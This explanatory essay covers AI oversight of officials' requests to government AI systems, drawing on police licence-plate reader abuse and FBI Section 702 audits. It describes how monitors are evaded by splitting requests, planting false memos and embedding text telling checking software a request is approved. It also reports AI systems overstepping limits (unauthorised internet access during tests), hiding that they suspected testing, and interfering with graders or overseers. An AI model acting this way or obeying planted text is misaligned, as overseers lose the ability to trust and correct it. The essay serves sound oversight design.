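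Unlike fixed rules, an oversight AI doesn't depend on someone foreseeing the particular abuse. In November 2025, for example, investigators arrested Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of licence-plate readers. He died the following April, before a trial. Have I Been Flocked, a website critical of the licence-plate reader company Flock, compiles police search logs from public records. Van Pelt reports in *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* that, in the website's data, Steffman ran 2,707 searches on only 42 plates, gave only four different reasons, and searched for one plate 411 times. A count of searches per plate would pick this out without a rule against stalking.

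The same data show two weaknesses. Another officer in Steffman's department had more warning signs than he did, so a reviewer working down the list would have looked at that officer first. And only 20 per cent of the searches for that one plate fell outside the hours the site treated as typical for him. If searches for one woman's car make up a large part of a man's activity on a system, they help determine what counts as normal for him. Comparing him with colleagues helps, unless they do the same thing. An officer in Niceville, Florida, whose department fired him over 192 improper searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. If the officer was right, software that compared each person with the department's usual behaviour would have found little unusual.

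Innocent people also depart from the pattern, and the software can only report that something has changed. A detective watching a suspect for months searches for the same plate repeatedly, and an auditor who moves to a new unit opens unfamiliar kinds of return.

### Reading the request against policy

In the third method, designers give a language model the agency's written policy, the relevant statutes, the log entry and the official's role. They ask it to identify the provisions that apply, decide whether the request complies, and list any further facts needed to be sure. For the twelve returns, the model might answer that staff may open a return only for a case assigned to them under the policy, and that the official cites no case. It might add that all twelve people belong to opposition parties, that the official mentions no suspected offence, and that a reviewer should ask who chose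 the names.

A model like this doesn't need a list of legislators, because it can recognise well-known politicians or look them up. It can also recognise that "check how complete these filings are" is much the same request in milder words. It can clear a request that a simple rule would flag, for example by pointing to a case file showing that the twelve shared an accountant whom the agency was already investigating. Its written reasons also give the reviewer something to check, which a suspicion score of 0.93 would not. For instance, someone can check within minutes whether the official really cited no case.

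The model can judge a request only from the documents it is given. If the official invents the accountant and puts a memo about him in the case file, the model may accept the story. The model needs the statute as well as the agency's manual, as Robodebt showed. Unlike fixed rules, it can also be misled by text written to influence it. The official writes part of what the model reads, and could include a sentence telling any checking software that the request has already been approved. Designers can tell the model to treat such text as evidence and never as an instruction, but this does not always work. The model can also misjudge an honest request, and how often that happens has to be measured.

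### One request split into twenty

Suppose the tax official expects monitoring and divides the job into twenty requests, spread over six weeks and five members of staff. Twelve are to open one opponent's return each, for reasons such as checking an address or explaining a late refund. Four are general questions about which deductions most often turn out to be false. Three are questions about what is typical for people in certain occupations. The last is for the government AI to turn some notes into a table.

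The rule against opening more than ten returns in one request never applies. The rule about legislators still does, because opening a legislator's return breaks it however the official divides the work. Splitting the work is therefore much less effective against rules about whom a request affects than against rules about how much one request does. But if the twelve are journalists and donors, who are not on the list, all twenty requests pass.

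Comparison with normal behaviour also works badly, because each of the five employees opens only two or three extra returns in six weeks, which is well within the usual variation. A language model that reads the requests one at a time will find a plausible reason for nearly all of them. It is most likely to flag the last request, because the notes contain the names of twelve government opponents and the faults in their returns. The official has to combine the pieces somewhere, so checking the results is a good way to detect a split request. But if he assembles the table by hand, the AI will have no combined result to check.

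To do better, the overseer has to group log entries that have something in common, such as the user, the taxpayer, the case number, the supervisor who gave the instruction or the file where the results were saved. Grouping by user would be enough to catch someone who splits a job into several requests and makes them all himself, but grouping by target also catches people who share the work. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten unauthorised Flock licence-plate searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system, according to the Institute for Justice. Those searches might look unremarkable in the deputy's own record, but a link between the plates and the co-worker could have shown who wanted them.

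The five tax employees each open different returns, so the requests are connected by the taxpayers' politics. Invented figures show how strong that evidence could be. Suppose the agency holds 10 million returns and its staff open 20,000 of them during the six weeks, or one in 500. If politics played no part, the expected number of returns opened among those of the opposition's 60 leading supporters would be about 0.12. Staff opened twelve, a hundred times as many. Even if prominent people's complicated finances made their returns five times as likely to be opened, the expected number would be only 0.6.

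This calculation works only if the overseer chose the 60 people before looking at the searches. Ten million taxpayers form an enormous number of possible groups, such as the members of a golf club or the graduates of one school, and some of them will look heavily targeted by chance. An overseer that searched for any targeted group would keep finding false patterns, so someone has to decide in advance which groups to protect. Party leaders are easy to list, but it would be dangerous for a government to hold a list of ordinary supporters.

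### Summaries of summaries

A large agency's logs may be far longer than a language model can read at once. One solution is to summarise them in layers. If the agency makes 100,000 requests in a month, the model could summarise them in batches of 100, which gives 1,000 summaries. It could then summarise those in groups of 50 and combine the resulting 20 summaries into one report for a reviewer. Each layer should link to the one below it, so that the reviewer can trace a worrying sentence back to the original requests.

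The split request shows how a summary can hide misuse. At the lowest layer, the model might describe one of the twelve searches as "a routine address check" and leave out the taxpayer's name. This is a fair summary of that search, but no higher layer can then reveal that the twelve checks concerned twelve opponents of the government. The model drops details before there is evidence of which ones will matter. Designers can reduce this loss by keeping names, case numbers and users attached to every summary, and by running the counts and comparisons on the original log as well. They can also group the requests by taxpayer or supervisor before summarising, instead of only by date.

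### Flock's Audit Assistance

Flock's Audit Assistance, launched in April 2026 as an option for police agencies, mainly flags departures from normal behaviour. *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (Augusta CEO, 2026) describes continuous monitoring for search patterns that "fall outside an agency's typical usage". Examples include repeated searches for one vehicle, searches by off-duty officers and bursts of searches in the middle of the night. The software alerts police supervisors, who decide what to do. Flock declined to tell the Post its exact criteria, saying that publishing them would help officers avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the criteria are any good.

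Most agencies did not turn the tool on. In early August, Flock said that roughly one in four had done so, and on 13 August it said that about a third of its 7,000 law enforcement agencies had, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Flock then announced that it would require every police customer to use the tool by the end of the year. Garrett Langley, the chief executive, said he had hoped local lawmakers would require such features, but they had not.

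Under the changes announced in August, the software will also lock out a user when it detects unusual searches, until an administrator has reviewed them, according to a CNN report in WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. The Post reported that Flock was still considering this feature, but *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) lists "proactive lockouts" among the changes. Every search will also need a case number, except emergency searches, which the software will flag automatically. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* notes that the announcement did not make clear what would stop an officer from lying about the reason for a search.

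Police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers in July after the tool flagged signs of misconduct, and Savannah fired six police employees in August after the tool's alerts prompted an investigation. In a July press release, Flock (2026) says that the tool has helped "several agencies" identify misuse that might otherwise have gone undetected. However, the company hasn't published how often the tool flags proper searches or misses improper ones. As the ACLU points out, nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95 per cent of them or 5 per cent. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that agencies shouldn't let the tool replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

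An audit in Atlanta shows how easily people can misread such figures. The city's police examined 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged 79 (0.07 per cent) for further investigation. CBS News' *Atlanta Mayor Andre Dickens to propose citywide Flock camera rules* does not say whether Audit Assistance produced the flags, but it reports the department's reminder that a flag is not a confirmed violation. Kiss 104 FM's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* reports that the audit found the other 99.93 per cent to be within policy, but a lack of flags shows only that the audit's method found nothing suspicious. If 200 officers had given false but plausible reasons for their searches, the audit might have counted those searches as proper too. To find out, the department would have to investigate a random sample of the unflagged searches.

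### How the misuse came to light

The Post's investigation, published about a week before Flock's announcement, found that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers of misusing licence-plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators and prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, former partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, has since catalogued 197 incidents, some of which involve other problems, such as wrongful stops.

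Routine monitoring found some of these officers, but outsiders exposed many others. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, the sheriff's office fired a deputy after a reporter's inquiry led it to thousands of searches for his former fiancée's plate. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, an investigation began after an officer's former girlfriend asked a court for protection. Steffman texted his former girlfriend that he had used a Flock camera to check on her, and promised not to do it again. Months later, she entered her plate on Have I Been Flocked and found hundreds of searches, many between midnight and 4 a.m. A judge denied her a restraining order because she could not prove the abuse was continuing. She then complained to the sheriff's office, as the judge had suggested, and it referred the case to state investigators.

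Audit Assistance did not exist at the time, and it might not have helped her much if it had. It sends its alerts to the agency's own supervisors, and in some towns the police chief administers the Flock system, so Steffman could have been responsible for reviewing a flag on his own searches. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* cites another chief, in Kansas, who faced similar accusations. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock, after a separate investigation found that the detective had misused it too.

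Steffman's former girlfriend could check her plate only because the public logs contained it. According to van Pelt, Flock has since removed officers' names and plate numbers from the audit logs that agencies share across its network, arguing that they put "officer safety" at risk. The company says its audit logs are permanent and nobody can alter them. Both can be true, because an agency can keep a complete log while other agencies and the public see a reduced one. There is a reason for some secrecy, since a drug dealer could use a public log to find out whether police were following him. But outsiders can spot repeated searches without seeing the plate itself. Van Pelt's analysis of Steffman used codes in place of plates, and the 411 searches for one car were still visible, although a code would not let a victim look herself up.

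Flock's defenders point out that known offenders are a tiny fraction of its 140,000 monthly users, and that the logs helped convict some of those offenders. Flock (2026) argues that people who abuse their position are less likely to be caught without such technology. The logs were valuable once someone had a reason to look, but the claim that misuse is rare is much weaker, because it rests only on officers who were caught. CBS News tracked more than 45 officers and officials in Georgia alone who resigned or were fired or investigated over alleged misuse between early August and the Atlanta audit in September. Some of that surge may be due to the software and some to the publicity, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. EFF raised a more basic objection in 2025, that audit logs record what an officer typed without the context needed to tell whether the search was legitimate,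 and that alerts may arrive after the harm and depend on local agencies to police themselves.

### Requests from senior officials

Flock's software can compare each search with a normal pattern because police officers run huge numbers of fairly similar searches. An AI overseeing presidents and ministers would have no such pattern. A minister might make ten significant requests of a government AI in a year, about a flood, a strike, a trade dispute and other things that have little in common, and that is far too few to establish what is usual. Comparing them with other leaders' requests would help little, because other ministers do different jobs and a country's previous leaders faced different events. If the system flags everything unfamiliar, it will flag nearly every request a minister makes. If its designers loosen the threshold until the flags stop, it will miss the improper requests too.

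Secrecy makes comparison even harder. A request about a military operation may be classified, so the overseer might see that an official opened certain files but not the intelligence that justified opening them. A minister also has more power than a police officer to change what is normal. If he orders a whole tax agency to examine charities that support the opposition, hundreds of employees will start making similar requests. Software that compares each employee with colleagues won't flag them, and software that keeps updating its averages will soon classify the campaign as normal. An overseer could reduce this problem by comparing the whole agency's requests with a fixed record from earlier years, although a lawful change of policy after an election would produce a similar jump in requests.

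A stalker searches for one car again and again, often at night and without a case, while an official who persecutes opponents can do it during office hours, with a case number and a superior's approval. Some police cases are already closer to the official's kind of misuse. The Institute for Justice describes a Texas deputy who, at the request of a woman's abusive partner, used 83,000 Flock cameras to look for her after she had allegedly had a medication abortion. A single search like that can do serious harm, so counting repeated searches is a poor defence.

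Fixed rules and policy checks carry over better to requests from senior officials, because they don't depend on having seen many similar requests. A rule could flag every request from a president's office that names an individual taxpayer. A language model could compare a single order with the statute that governs it, if it had clearance to read the order. Linking related requests also matters more at this level, because senior people usually act through others. If a president asks for twelve tax returns in a conversation and an audit clerk types the request, the log will contain only the clerk's name unless the system requires the clerk to record who asked.

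## How far one AI can be trusted to judge another

When an AI monitor checks a senior official's order against a statute, the result depends on a language model's judgement. Before relying on that judgement, a government would need to know how often the model recognises improper requests and whether it misses the same ones as the AI it watches. Outsiders would also need some way to check the answers.

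### Recognising an improper request

An overseer can miss improper requests or flag proper ones. Its *detection rate* is the share of improper requests it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of proper requests it flags. A single accuracy figure hides both, because an overseer that flags nothing will be right almost every time if almost every request is proper. Scores on legal tests don't supply these rates, because a test question usually states the facts, whereas the tax official can lie about them by inventing a shared accountant.

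AI monitoring in general is still hard to evaluate. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of its hacking skills. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's sessions), and the agent found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth.

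Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged (about 2 per cent). The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Four known cases are too few to establish a detection rate. A reviewer that missed one incident in three would still have about a 20 per cent chance of finding all four (two-thirds to the fourth power). Each incident also involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, whereas an improper tax request might be a single sentence in ordinary wording.

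Researchers can measure a judge's errors more directly when they have an answer key. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions in 14 subjects as right or wrong, without seeing the key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family. The smaller model had answered only 41 per cent correctly on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

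If the smaller model did about as well without the options, the judge failed to catch at least 30 of the 59 wrong answers in every 100. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would make far fewer mistakes on the same questions. The questions were also academic, and none asked whether an official had a proper reason for a search. But an overseer with no independent record is in much the same position as these judges, because it can only assess whether an explanation seems right.

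A tax agency could measure the error rates of its overseer. Suppose its lawyers write 300 improper requests and mix them into a copy of the log with 3,000 real requests that investigators have already cleared. If the overseer flags 240 of the planted requests and 60 of the cleared ones, its detection rate is 80 per cent and its false positive rate is 2 per cent. The detection rate applies only to the kinds of misuse that the lawyers thought of, so the overseer could catch a much smaller share of an inventive official's improper requests.

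### When both systems miss the same request

Suppose a government AI trained to refuse improper requests still carries out 10 per cent of them, and the oversight AI also misses 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 improper requests, the government AI carries out 100. If the two systems' errors are independent, meaning that a failure by the government AI makes a failure by the overseer no more likely, the overseer misses 10 of those 100, so 1 per cent of improper requests get past both. If the two systems fail on exactly the same requests, all 100 get past both, and the overseer catches only requests that the government AI had already refused.

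Real systems will probably be somewhere in between. A measure called *error consistency* compares how often two systems are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two systems are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of cases and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, that is 9 points above chance, out of a possible 18, which gives an error consistency of 0.5. In the tax example, both would then miss 55 of the 1,000 improper requests, more than five times the 10 expected if their errors were independent.

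Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for whether two models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are. Confidence matters because two overseers that put the chance of misuse at 49 and 51 per cent have made nearly the same judgement, even if the first passes the request and the second flags it. The researchers then used two large sets of multiple-choice questions to compare each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar errors, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

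This is a reason to doubt that buying the overseer from a second company makes it independent. However, the study covers models released by early 2025, and its trend doesn't show how much any two current systems' errors overlap when they judge officials' requests. The agency could find out by giving both of its systems the same planted requests and comparing their failures.

The judges in the study also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Earlier work had found that models favour their own outputs, and some public rankings try to avoid this by not letting a model judge itself. The new result suggests that excluding the model itself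 isn't enough.

"Favour" may be the wrong word, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not establish its cause. Whatever the cause, the effect on oversight is the same. If the tax official puts a false memo about the accountant in the case file and the government AI accepts it, an overseer built on a similar model may well accept it too.

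A weaker model can still add something if it is different enough. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones. The larger models then correctly answered 42.2 per cent of the questions that a smaller model had got right but that the larger model got wrong when trained on the correct answers instead, so they had learned something from the smaller models. An agency choosing an overseer should consider how its errors differ from the government AI's as well as how capable it is. Fixed rules are also useful because they don't fail on the same requests as a language model.

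### Teams of AI agents

An agency with a long log might divide the oversight among several AI agents, with one checking case numbers, another reading the stated reasons and a third writing summaries. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that dividing work this way can produce failures that a single agent would avoid. For each of five Claude models, they compared single agents with teams of agents that all ran on that model. None of the tasks involved government work or monitoring for misuse.

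In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No software could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

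In the basic team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An agency therefore can't assume that a more capable model will fix the problem, or that a team will do well on one task because it did well on another.

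Much of the trouble on the sepsis task came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coders mostly kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, discover that it was sending sick patients home, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents, although the link was weaker for the news recommender.

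The researchers had a Claude model identify these behaviours in the transcripts, so this result depends on an AI judge too. They required the model to support each positive finding with an exact quotation. An oversight AI should likewise have to quote the log for each positive finding.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the basic team. The lead alone added about 26 points, and the written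 requirements alone added about 15.

In another experiment, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate election sentiment. The researchers placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation and gave it authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, which showed the clearest problem on this task, teams with such a lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

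This suggests making one agent in a team of oversight agents responsible for determining whether the agency as a whole is misusing its AI. That agent would need access to every log entry and a way to send cases directly to a human reviewer. When the tax official splits his job into twenty requests, an agent that checks only case numbers has no reason to connect them, and each of the others may leave that to another agent. A lead agent would not solve the problem of shared errors, because if it runs on the same model as the rest of the team, the same false memo could mislead all of them.

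### Checking the overseer from outside

Forethought argues that AI is easier to audit than people, partly because models write out their reasoning before they act, but this written reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. AISI also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

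An oversight AI might approve a request for reasons its explanation omits. A reviewer could check the facts the explanation cites, such as whether the official had a case number, but could not be sure that those facts determined the result.

Researchers are instead trying to read a model's reasons from its *activations*, the long lists of numbers in which it represents information as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put an activation into words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the words must have preserved much of the information.

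When Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This is a problem for an agency that plants improper requests to measure how often its overseer detects them. If the overseer recognises them as a test and examines them more carefully than usual, the measured detection rate will be too high.

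The descriptions can also be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful explanations. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An outside inspector would also need access to the overseer's activations, which a supplier might refuse to give. A government could avoid this problem by using a model whose internals are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for several popular models of this kind.

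Outsiders can also examine a developer's evidence that its systems are safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

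An AI's limited capabilities would not reassure a government much, because looking up a rival's tax return takes very little skill. The government would have to rely on the safeguards instead, and the reviewers found that part of the argument weaker.

The review also shows how much outside scrutiny depends on what reviewers may see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

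METR had far more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. According to METR, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Similar terms would suit a government overseer that handles classified requests. The public would not see the secret evidence, but legislators with clearance would know that it existed and could ask for it.

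Preparing for an outside check can be useful in itself. Anthropic was assembling material to share with METR when it found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

Inspectors also have to consider that an AI overseer might misbehave, not just make honest mistakes. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic said in an October 2026 filing to US regulators that AI systems assigned to assess other models had shown misaligned behaviour, and that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. Such a review may find errors, but it is weak evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

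### Whether the overseer only has to beat human audit

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that ordinary monitoring might be ineffective when AI agents make decisions that nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Using a second AI to monitor them helps with speed and scale, but adds another system whose decisions may be hard to interpret.

A defender of AI oversight can reply that the overseer only has to improve on the human audits it supplements. Those audits can be very poor, as the unnoticed "la la la la" searches in Norfolk showed. Suppose, with invented figures, that human auditors read a random 1 per cent of an agency's requests and recognise 90 per cent of the improper ones they read. They would find 0.9 per cent of all improper requests. An AI that reads every request and recognises only 30 per cent of the improper ones would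 find about 33 times as many. Even a mediocre overseer could therefore be worth having, if its false positives don't use up the reviewers' time.

This reply works for an AI that supplements human auditors, but not for one that replaces them. The auditors choose requests at random, so every improper request has some chance of reaching a person. The AI's failures are more systematic, so if it misses one kind of misuse today, it will probably miss it again tomorrow. Suppose an official makes 200 improper requests of a kind that the AI never recognises. Auditors who have a 0.9 per cent chance of catching each request have about an 84 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the agency had replaced its auditors with the AI, the official could continue indefinitely.

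## What triggers human review

An oversight AI can have lasting blind spots, so oversight also needs *triggers*, which are conditions that send a request or action to human review whether or not the AI has flagged it. The rules for FBI searches of foreign-intelligence data combine several kinds of trigger, and auditors have published figures on how they work.

### The kinds of trigger

One kind of trigger depends on whom the request is about. A tax agency might require a person to review every request that opens the return of a politician, a journalist or a religious body, because governments have unusually strong motives to harass them, and harassing one can silence many others. A flag doesn't imply that the official did anything wrong, and most flagged requests will be proper. This trigger protects only people in the listed groups, so it would not have covered the woman in Georgia who found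 hundreds of police searches for her own number plate.

Another kind of trigger depends on how many people the request affects. Robodebt's averaging method would have produced one wrong bill if the government had used it on one person, but the government used it on more than 400,000. This trigger has to count related requests together, because an official can split a large job into small ones.

Reviewers also need to see actions that are serious or hard to reverse. If a tax AI freezes a company's bank account, the company may go bankrupt before anyone corrects a mistake. An agency could require a person to approve every freeze, even when the paperwork is in order. This also guards against honest errors, such as freezing the account of another company with a similar name.

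An oversight AI can trigger human review by giving a request a high suspicion score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agency might send every request above 0.8 to a person, setting the threshold according to how many cases the reviewers can handle. An agency with two overseers can also send a person any request on which they disagree. Suppose each overseer misses 10 per cent of improper requests. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 180 of every 1,000 improper requests and both miss 10. If their errors overlap more, with an error consistency of 0.5, they will disagree on only 90 and both miss 55. Fewer disagreements can therefore mean that the overseers miss more of the same requests, rather than that officials are behaving better.

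Complaints and random audits can trigger human review even when a request looks ordinary to every overseer. An employee or the person affected can report facts that no log contains, such as a divorce or a grudge. An official can't word a request to avoid a random audit, and the agency can use the audit results to estimate how much misuse the other triggers miss.

### Before the act or after it

A person can review a request before the government AI acts on it, or audit it afterwards. Requiring approval first can prevent harm, but it also delays proper requests, and the reviewer can judge only what the official plans to do. An auditor can see what the official actually did and compare it with months of other requests, but can't restore the privacy of someone whose tax return the official has already read. An agency has reason to use both, because an official can get approval for one thing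 and do another.

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew a different distinction in a 1984 article on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress checks a sample of an agency's work for violations on its own initiative. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to notice violations and take them to the agency, the courts or Congress. For example, it might make an agency publish its decisions, or let people sue over them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms. With patrols, it spends time on conduct that nobody minds and still misses many violations, while alarms let members of Congress help voters who have a grievance and take credit for the remedy.

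Audits are patrols, and complaints are alarms. An oversight AI weakens the cost argument against audits, because it can check every request cheaply. Complaints also work only if someone outside the agency notices the problem. People know when they lose a welfare payment, but they usually don't know when an official has read their tax return. Oversight of secret searches therefore depends heavily on audits, and the FBI's searches of intelligence data are among the most secret.

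### The FBI and Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, lets US agencies collect the calls, emails and texts of foreigners abroad, with compelled help from American communications companies. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that this affects hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the programme's procedures every year, but the agencies don't need a court order for each foreigner. They may not target Americans, but they may collect messages that Americans send to targeted foreigners.

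The FBI receives the communications of only about 3 per cent of the targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations. Its staff can search these communications without a warrant for an American's name, phone number or email address. The FBI calls this a *US-person query*, and the "person" can also be an American company or association. Staff must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and choose search terms that return little else.

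The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) describes how FBI staff broke these rules in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). From about 2016, reviewers in the department's National Security Division found a growing number of improper searches. In 2018, the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as staff applied them, were inconsistent with the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The violations continued, with staff searching for members of Congress and for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. Staff also ran *batch searches*, which check many terms at once under one justification, on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Many other improper searches were accidental, because the FBI's systems included Section 702 data unless the user opted out.

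The FBI introduced several rounds of reforms. In April 2024, Congress wrote many of them into law and added more in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act requires these steps before a search:

| Subject of the search | Required step |
|---|---|
| Any US person | The user writes down the specific facts that justify the search, and an FBI supervisor or attorney approves it |
| An elected official, a president's or governor's appointee, a candidate, a political organisation or someone prominent in one, a media organisation or one of its members | The FBI's Deputy Director approves it |
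| A religious organisation or someone prominent in one | An FBI attorney approves it |
| Many terms at once (a batch search) | An FBI attorney approves it |

The FBI is stricter than the act and lets only attorneys approve ordinary US-person searches. Staff can skip that approval if they reasonably believe the search could help avert a threat of death or serious injury.

Political appointees may not take part in approving batch searches or *sensitive* searches, the FBI's term for searches about political, media or religious figures. The FBI told the inspector general that its Director is its only political appointee, which makes the ban narrow. Dan Bongino was not a career FBI employee before he became Deputy Director in March 2025, but the bureau appointed him to a career post, so the ban did not stop him from approving searches about politicians and journalists.

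The act also required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI identified as a US-person query. When the FBI searches for a member of Congress by name, it must promptly notify that member and congressional leaders, unless the Director decides that this would impede an investigation. The notice alerts members to searches they would otherwise be unlikely to discover. The FBI said it had sent no such notices in the year to April 2025.

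### Whether the audit duty still applies

The legal duty to audit every US-person search appears to have ended. The 2024 act set it to end on 20 April 2026, when Section 702 was also due to expire, or earlier if the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own audit process. The Straits Times' *What is FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that Congress extended Section 702 twice, until 12 June. It is unclear whether the extensions also prolonged the audit duty. Congress then let Section 702 lapse. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that collection continues because the surveillance court had authorised it until March 2027.

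The audits seem to continue as a policy. DOJ OIG recommended that the National Security Division keep reviewing every US-person search regardless of what happened to the law, and the FBI replied that it would keep working with the division to do so. FBI Director Kash Patel has since told Congress that the bureau runs a "continuous double audit", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* But officials can drop a policy more easily than a legal duty. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes a bill the House passed in April, under which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would review every US-person search monthly. In June, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

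### How many searches the FBI makes

The published totals have fallen enormously, but the government also switched from counting every search to counting each search term only once. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* gives the older totals, and the inspector general's review includes recalculated figures for the same years.

| Year to November | Every search | Each term counted once |
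|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

The FBI's searches fell by about 52 per cent from 2022 to 2023 when both years are counted the same way. Comparing the totals of 200,000 for 2022 and 57,094 for 2023 gives a fall of more than 70 per cent because they were counted differently. The 2021 total is also unusual because it includes large batch searches for an investigation into foreign hackers trying to compromise American infrastructure. The last two totals are too low because the FBI did not log searches that staff made with one of its filters.

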